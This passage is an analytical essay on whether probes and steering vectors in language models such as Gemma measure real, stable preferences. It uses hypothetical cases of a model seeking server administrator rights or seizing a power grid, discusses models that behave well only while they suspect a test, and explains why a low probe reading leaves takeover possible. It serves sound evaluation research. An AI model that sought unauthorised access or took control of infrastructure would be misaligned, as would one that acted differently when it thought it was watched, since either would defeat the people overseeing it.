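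The model may have had a *standing preference* for such rights before anyone mentioned the server. Or it may have had a preference *formed on the spot*. Perhaps it already favoured technical problems and avoided dull work, and together these tendencies led it to favour the rights when it read the description. It's also possible that the model never favoured the rights and the researchers made a *lucky extrapolation*. If the model tends to pick the option with the longer description, and the probe responds to length, the prediction will succeed whenever the server's description is longer.

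### Already there, or formed on the spot?

A trained network's parameters, together with the prompt, determine how likely it is to make each choice. In that sense, the parameters already contain every choice it would ever make. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) distinguishes *occurrent* attitudes, which are active at the moment, from *dispositional* attitudes, which are usually inactive. He suggests that a network would encode occurrent attitudes in its activations and dispositional ones in its weights. A sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional. Chalmers adds that a system may have infinitely many dispositional attitudes, since anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*.

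If dispositions are so plentiful, a standing preference is easy to have. But being able to work something out is different from already believing it. Most adults can work out that 17 × 23 is less than 400, though few believed it before somebody asked. Similarly, a model might be able to work out a preference about the test server without having had one beforehand.

Some experiments would help to tell the three stories apart. This table gives the result that each story predicts in the example:

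| Experiment | Standing preference | Formed on the spot | Lucky extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| describe the same rights in many ways | choices stay much the same | choices depend on which features the wording brings out | choices follow length |
| retrain the model to avoid technical problems | preference lasts, at least at first | preference disappears | no change |
| make both descriptions equally long | no change | no change | preference disappears |

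The retraining experiment is the most informative about the first two columns, but it's also the hardest to interpret, because retraining on technical problems could directly change how the model evaluates servers. A model might also fall in between. It has read a lot by people who enjoy having administrator rights, so it could have a weak stored evaluation that the details of the offer strengthen or reverse.

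The probe alone can't show whether the preference formed on the spot, because it takes its reading only after the network has processed the description. A correct forecast from feature weights would be slightly better evidence that it did, because it would show that the option's known features were enough to predict the preference.

### What theories of desire require

According to *Desire* (2009) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to act to bring it about. Someone can want a mango without going to the shop for one. The theory also allows for desires about options that nobody has offered, since a disposition can exist without an opportunity to act on it.

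In its simplest form, the theory counts too much as desire, because it implies that a person who tends to stutter wants to stutter. Many philosophers therefore prefer a version in which someone who desires a thing is disposed to do whatever they *believe* is likely to bring it about. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes a similar formulation from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Under this version, the model that picks long descriptions doesn't want the rights. It takes them when they appear as the longer of two options, but it wouldn't fill in a form to get them. If a model picks the rights, fills in the form and asks for the password when it's missing, a dispositional theorist could say that it wants them. It wouldn't matter much whether the preference was stored or newly formed, as long as the tendency was stable.

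One objection to the improved version is a particular problem for language models. The philosopher Dennis Stampe imagined a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will cause a double fault, becomes nervous, and serves that way. The belief produced the action, but the player didn't want to double fault. In much of the fiction that language models learn to predict, an AI seizes a computer when it gets the chance. A model might therefore take the rights without wanting them, because it expects the AI in the conversation to take them. To test for this, researchers could tell the model that AIs in its position nearly always decline, and see whether it still finds a way to get the rights.

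On a representational view, a preference requires an internal state that is about the option, so predicting choices well isn't enough to establish one. Chalmers describes two common principles for deciding what a state represents. The first goes by the information the state carries, which is roughly what a probe measures, and the second by how the system uses the state, which is roughly what steering tests. He reports that most theorists doubt either principle is sufficient alone. A lucky extrapolation doesn't meet the representational requirement. A preference formed on the spot can meet it, but only once the network represents the option. A standing preference would require something in the weights that concerns these rights in particular, and none of the probes in the studies of preference examines the weights.

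An evaluative state at the right place in the text may still be about the wrong thing. Chalmers points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active both in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". Similarly, a high value at the words "administrator rights" might be about the model having the rights, the user having them, or somebody keeping them secure. He describes an experiment by Feng and colleagues that deals with a simpler version of the problem. One probe finds names, another finds countries, and a third finds which name goes with which country, so together they can output a statement such as "Greg lives in Italy". Nobody seems to have built the equivalent for value, which would have to identify whose control of the server the model evaluates as good.

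Other theories of desire lead to different conclusions. If to desire something is for it to appear good, an evaluative representation comes close to qualifying as a desire. If desires are whatever drives reward-based learning, a chatbot whose parameters no longer change has at best an unusual kind of desire. If desire depends on pleasure, these experiments don't measure what matters, and *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* says that its evaluative representations come from choices, not felt experience.

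Philosophers also disagree about whether current systems qualify at all. *AI Wellbeing*, by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, finds that on almost all the theories it considers, *language agents* (language models combined with other software that lets them act) can have beliefs and desires. Patrick Butlin, one of Gilg's co-authors, replies in another paper that such systems may not be agents, since they select what to do by querying a language model. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, his handbook chapter *Desire in AI* considers arguments on both sides. One consideration in favour is that many AI systems learn by reinforcement, and similar learning is associated with desire in humans and animals. The abstract also suggests that AI can help philosophers evaluate proposed conditions for desire. The model that picks long descriptions is a small example, because two versions of the dispositional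 theory have different implications for it.

### Four standards, moved from belief to value

Herrmann and Levinstein, who showed that truth probes fail on negated sentences, have also proposed what a better probe should find. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets four standards for an internal state to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. Some of the standards change considerably when applied to value instead of belief.

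*Accuracy* means that the beliefs decoded from the model should mostly be true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. No outside fact makes a preference correct, so the nearest equivalent is that the reading should predict the model's choices where they are clear, for example where the model picks the same task nearly every time, whichever task is listed first. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that on any usable set of test questions, truth coincides with other properties, such as being true and believed by most Westerners. Similarly, a reading of a chatbot's preferences might instead track what people expect a helpful assistant to pick. On ordinary tasks this is nearly the same as what the chatbot picks, but the two could differ on the test server.

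*Coherence* constrains value less than belief. Anyone who is 60 per cent sure of one claim can be at most 60 per cent sure of that claim and another together. No such rule applies to value, since a model might like two things separately and dislike them together, or the reverse. But rewording an option without changing it should not change its value, and a gamble's value should fall between the values of its prizes. If a model values proofreading at 2 and the server at 5, a fair coin toss between them should be worth 3.5, or at least something between 2 and 5. A model that likes or dislikes gambling for its own sake would be an exception. Researchers can check coherence without knowing the true value of anything, but it is not enough by itself, because the preferences of an average user could be just as coherent.

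*Uniformity* requires one decoding method to work across subjects. Meeting this standard would justify applying a probe to a new kind of option. Herrmann and Levinstein regard it as pragmatic, because it makes a representation useful to the researcher. A network could have perfectly good preferences but represent those about mathematics along one direction and those about servers along another, so that no single probe would find both. Gemma's preference vector works fairly well across topics, but less well when the model plays other characters.

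*Use* means that the model relies on the state in the way appropriate to a belief when it decides what to output. This is hard to test for beliefs, because a belief's effect depends on the model's goal. For example, an honest model and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs, but they behave differently. Value is easier to test, since raising an option's value should make the model more likely to choose it whatever else it believes. Gemma passes this test when researchers steer it, although it makes nearly all the same choices without the vector. A more demanding test would be whether the same state also affects how hard the model works and what it plans.

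Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time. But a reading of value can forecast a model's response to an offer only if the evaluation lasts until the offer is made. In between, the model may hold a long conversation or go through further training.

### Is there a stable preference for the reading to match?

Everything so far assumes that the model has some definite preference to read. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, give a reason to doubt this. ("Probing" here means asking questions, not fitting a probe to activations.) They gave language models multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey, such as how important family is in life, and then changed details that shouldn't matter. They started the model's reply with words like "Certainly! I would select option", reversed the order of the answer labels,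 or replaced A to D with numbers. They recorded answers in three ways: from the probability of the answer's label, from the probability of the whole answer, and from the text the model wrote. With all three methods, the answers varied a great deal when these details changed.

Steering results can also depend on the format. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports a test in which Gemma rated 200 tasks one at a time instead of choosing between two. Adding the preference vector at the words of the task had shifted choices, but it had no noticeable effect on the ratings. Adding it at the marker that opens the model's turn raised the ratings, though the increase was clear in only two of the three response formats. If the vector encoded a single preference that the model uses for every purpose, its effects should have been more consistent.

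The format matters even more when researchers turn utilities into *exchange rates*, as Mazeika and colleagues did to compare how much models value the lives of different groups. If a model's utility for saving $N$ people follows $a \ln N + b$, with the same $a$ for two groups, it will be indifferent between them when

$$\frac{N_2}{N_1} = e^{(b_1-b_2)/a}$$

If $a = 0.5$, the two values of $b$ differ by 1, and each option has a spread of 1, the model picks the first group 76 per cent of the time when the numbers of lives are equal. The formula then implies that one life in the first group is worth 7.4 in the second. So a moderate lean in a forced choice can look like an extreme moral view. The lean might not even concern the worth of lives, since a model could pick the group that it assumes gets less help from elsewhere.

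The best reply is that fitted utilities replicate. When the same author repeated the measurement of Gemma's task preferences three times with new random seeds, the utilities correlated at 0.94 with the originals. Gemma therefore can't have been choosing at random, and it has consistent preferences for a reading to match. Each task's utility is also based on about 15 comparisons, which averages out much of the instability in single answers.

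The repeat runs changed the seed but kept the format, so they don't show that Gemma would rank the tasks the same way if it could decline both, rated them separately, or had to give something up to get its choice. If the format biases every comparison, the bias will recur in each run and averaging won't remove it. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of two OpenAI models changed little when the questions were reworded or translated, which answers part of this worry, though the questions were still forced choices. The correlation also covers a whole pool of tasks, with mathematics near the top and harmful requests near the bottom, so it could stay high even if a few unusual options moved a long way between runs. There is good evidence, then, that Gemma has stable preferences among ordinary tasks when it must pick one and do it, but it is much less certain that it has preferences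 that don't depend on how it is asked.

### From a described offer to a real one

A model that values an option in a description might still turn down a real offer of it, for example because it doesn't believe the offer. Suppose it would take the server rights 80 per cent of the time when it thinks they are real and 30 per cent of the time when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test half the time, it will take them 55 per cent of the time overall. A reading of 80 per cent would then look wrong even though it was right about the preference. Behaviour can also mislead in the opposite direction, if a model behaves well only while it suspects a test.

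The model may also doubt that it can administer a server, or have a stronger reason to do something else, such as a user who needs the proofreading within the hour. Or it may keep thinking after the probe's reading and notice that the rights would let it delete other people's files. If the model turned down the rights for any of these reasons, that would not show that the first evaluation was absent.

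*Do LLMs Have Desires?* tested whether seven language models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. The researchers first measured each model's preferences with paired choices. They then asked it to write a competition entry and told it what a sponsor would fund if the entry won, such as a project to save 60 giant pandas. The outcome came from either the top or bottom third of that model's preferences. The entries covered four kinds of writing, including persuasive essays and translations from Chinese, and a panel of three language models judged them.

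No model wrote reliably better for the outcomes it preferred on any of the four tasks. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives didn't produce better writing than no stated outcome. The models were able to improve, because simply telling them to try harder made the writing better. The researchers also tracked 59 features of the text, such as length and rare words, and counted how many moved in the direction that the judges favoured:

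| Change to the prompt | Features that moved the favoured way (%) |
|---|---|
| telling the model to make its best effort | 88.1 |
| calling it "world-class" | 66.1 |
| offering an outcome it prefers | 52.5 |
| attaching a harmful outcome | 40.7 |

The report concludes that paired choices don't reveal desires that motivate behaviour. A reader objected that the models could probably tell the sponsor was fictional. The researchers answered that harmful outcomes in the same prompts did make the writing worse, and that suspicion seldom appeared in the models' written reasoning. This answer is fair but not conclusive, because training to avoid harm could make a model hold back even when the scenario is obviously fictional.

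The experiment also doesn't rule out another explanation. Chatbots are trained to do each task well whoever benefits, so their preferences might affect what they choose without affecting how well they write. Similarly, a professional translator may care a great deal about pandas and still translate equally well for every client. The result is still a serious problem for anyone who infers from stated preferences that a model would *pursue* an outcome. It bears less directly on Gilg and colleagues' preference vector, which comes from choices between tasks that Gemma then had to carry out.

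Shen and colleagues found a similar gap without any incentives. They wrote scenarios to match the survey questions, such as one in which a spouse suggests that elderly parents move in, and asked the models to rate two possible responses. The models' survey answers correlated only weakly with these ratings. Since the ratings concerned what a fictional person should do, this gap is between two kinds of description, and any gap between descriptions and responses to a real offer would be additional.

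### What a low reading leaves open

For the power grid, developers would hope for a negative value or one near zero. If the probe had passed its earlier tests, such a reading would be somewhat reassuring, but the model could still take over the grid in several ways.

A model that assigns a low value to taking over a power grid, considered in isolation, could still do it. It might expect the alternative to be something it disliked more, such as failing at a task it cared about. In the multinomial logit, an option valued at −2 is chosen over one valued at −5 about 95 per cent of the time. The model might also want the grid only as a means to a goal that the description didn't mention, or take it because a user told it to.

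The reading could also miss an evaluation that the model forms along directions the probe ignores, or forms only after reasoning for a while or while playing a different character. The wording of an option could hide what matters, since "restore service by assuming control of the network" may get a different value from "seize the power grid". A value near zero is also ambiguous, because strong reasons for and against can cancel out. If the model gives the takeover +6 for what it would achieve and −6 for the harm, a small change in circumstances could lead it to favor or oppose the takeover, which wouldn't happen if it were indifferent.

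Finally, a model can still make an unlikely choice. If it has a 5 per cent chance of choosing a takeover each time it is offered one, and each choice is independent, the chance of at least one takeover in 100 offers is more than 99 per cent. A few trial offers might not reveal the danger. Shen and colleagues note that with a common setting that favours more likely answers, an answer with a probability of 10 per cent has an 81 per cent chance of never appearing in five samples.
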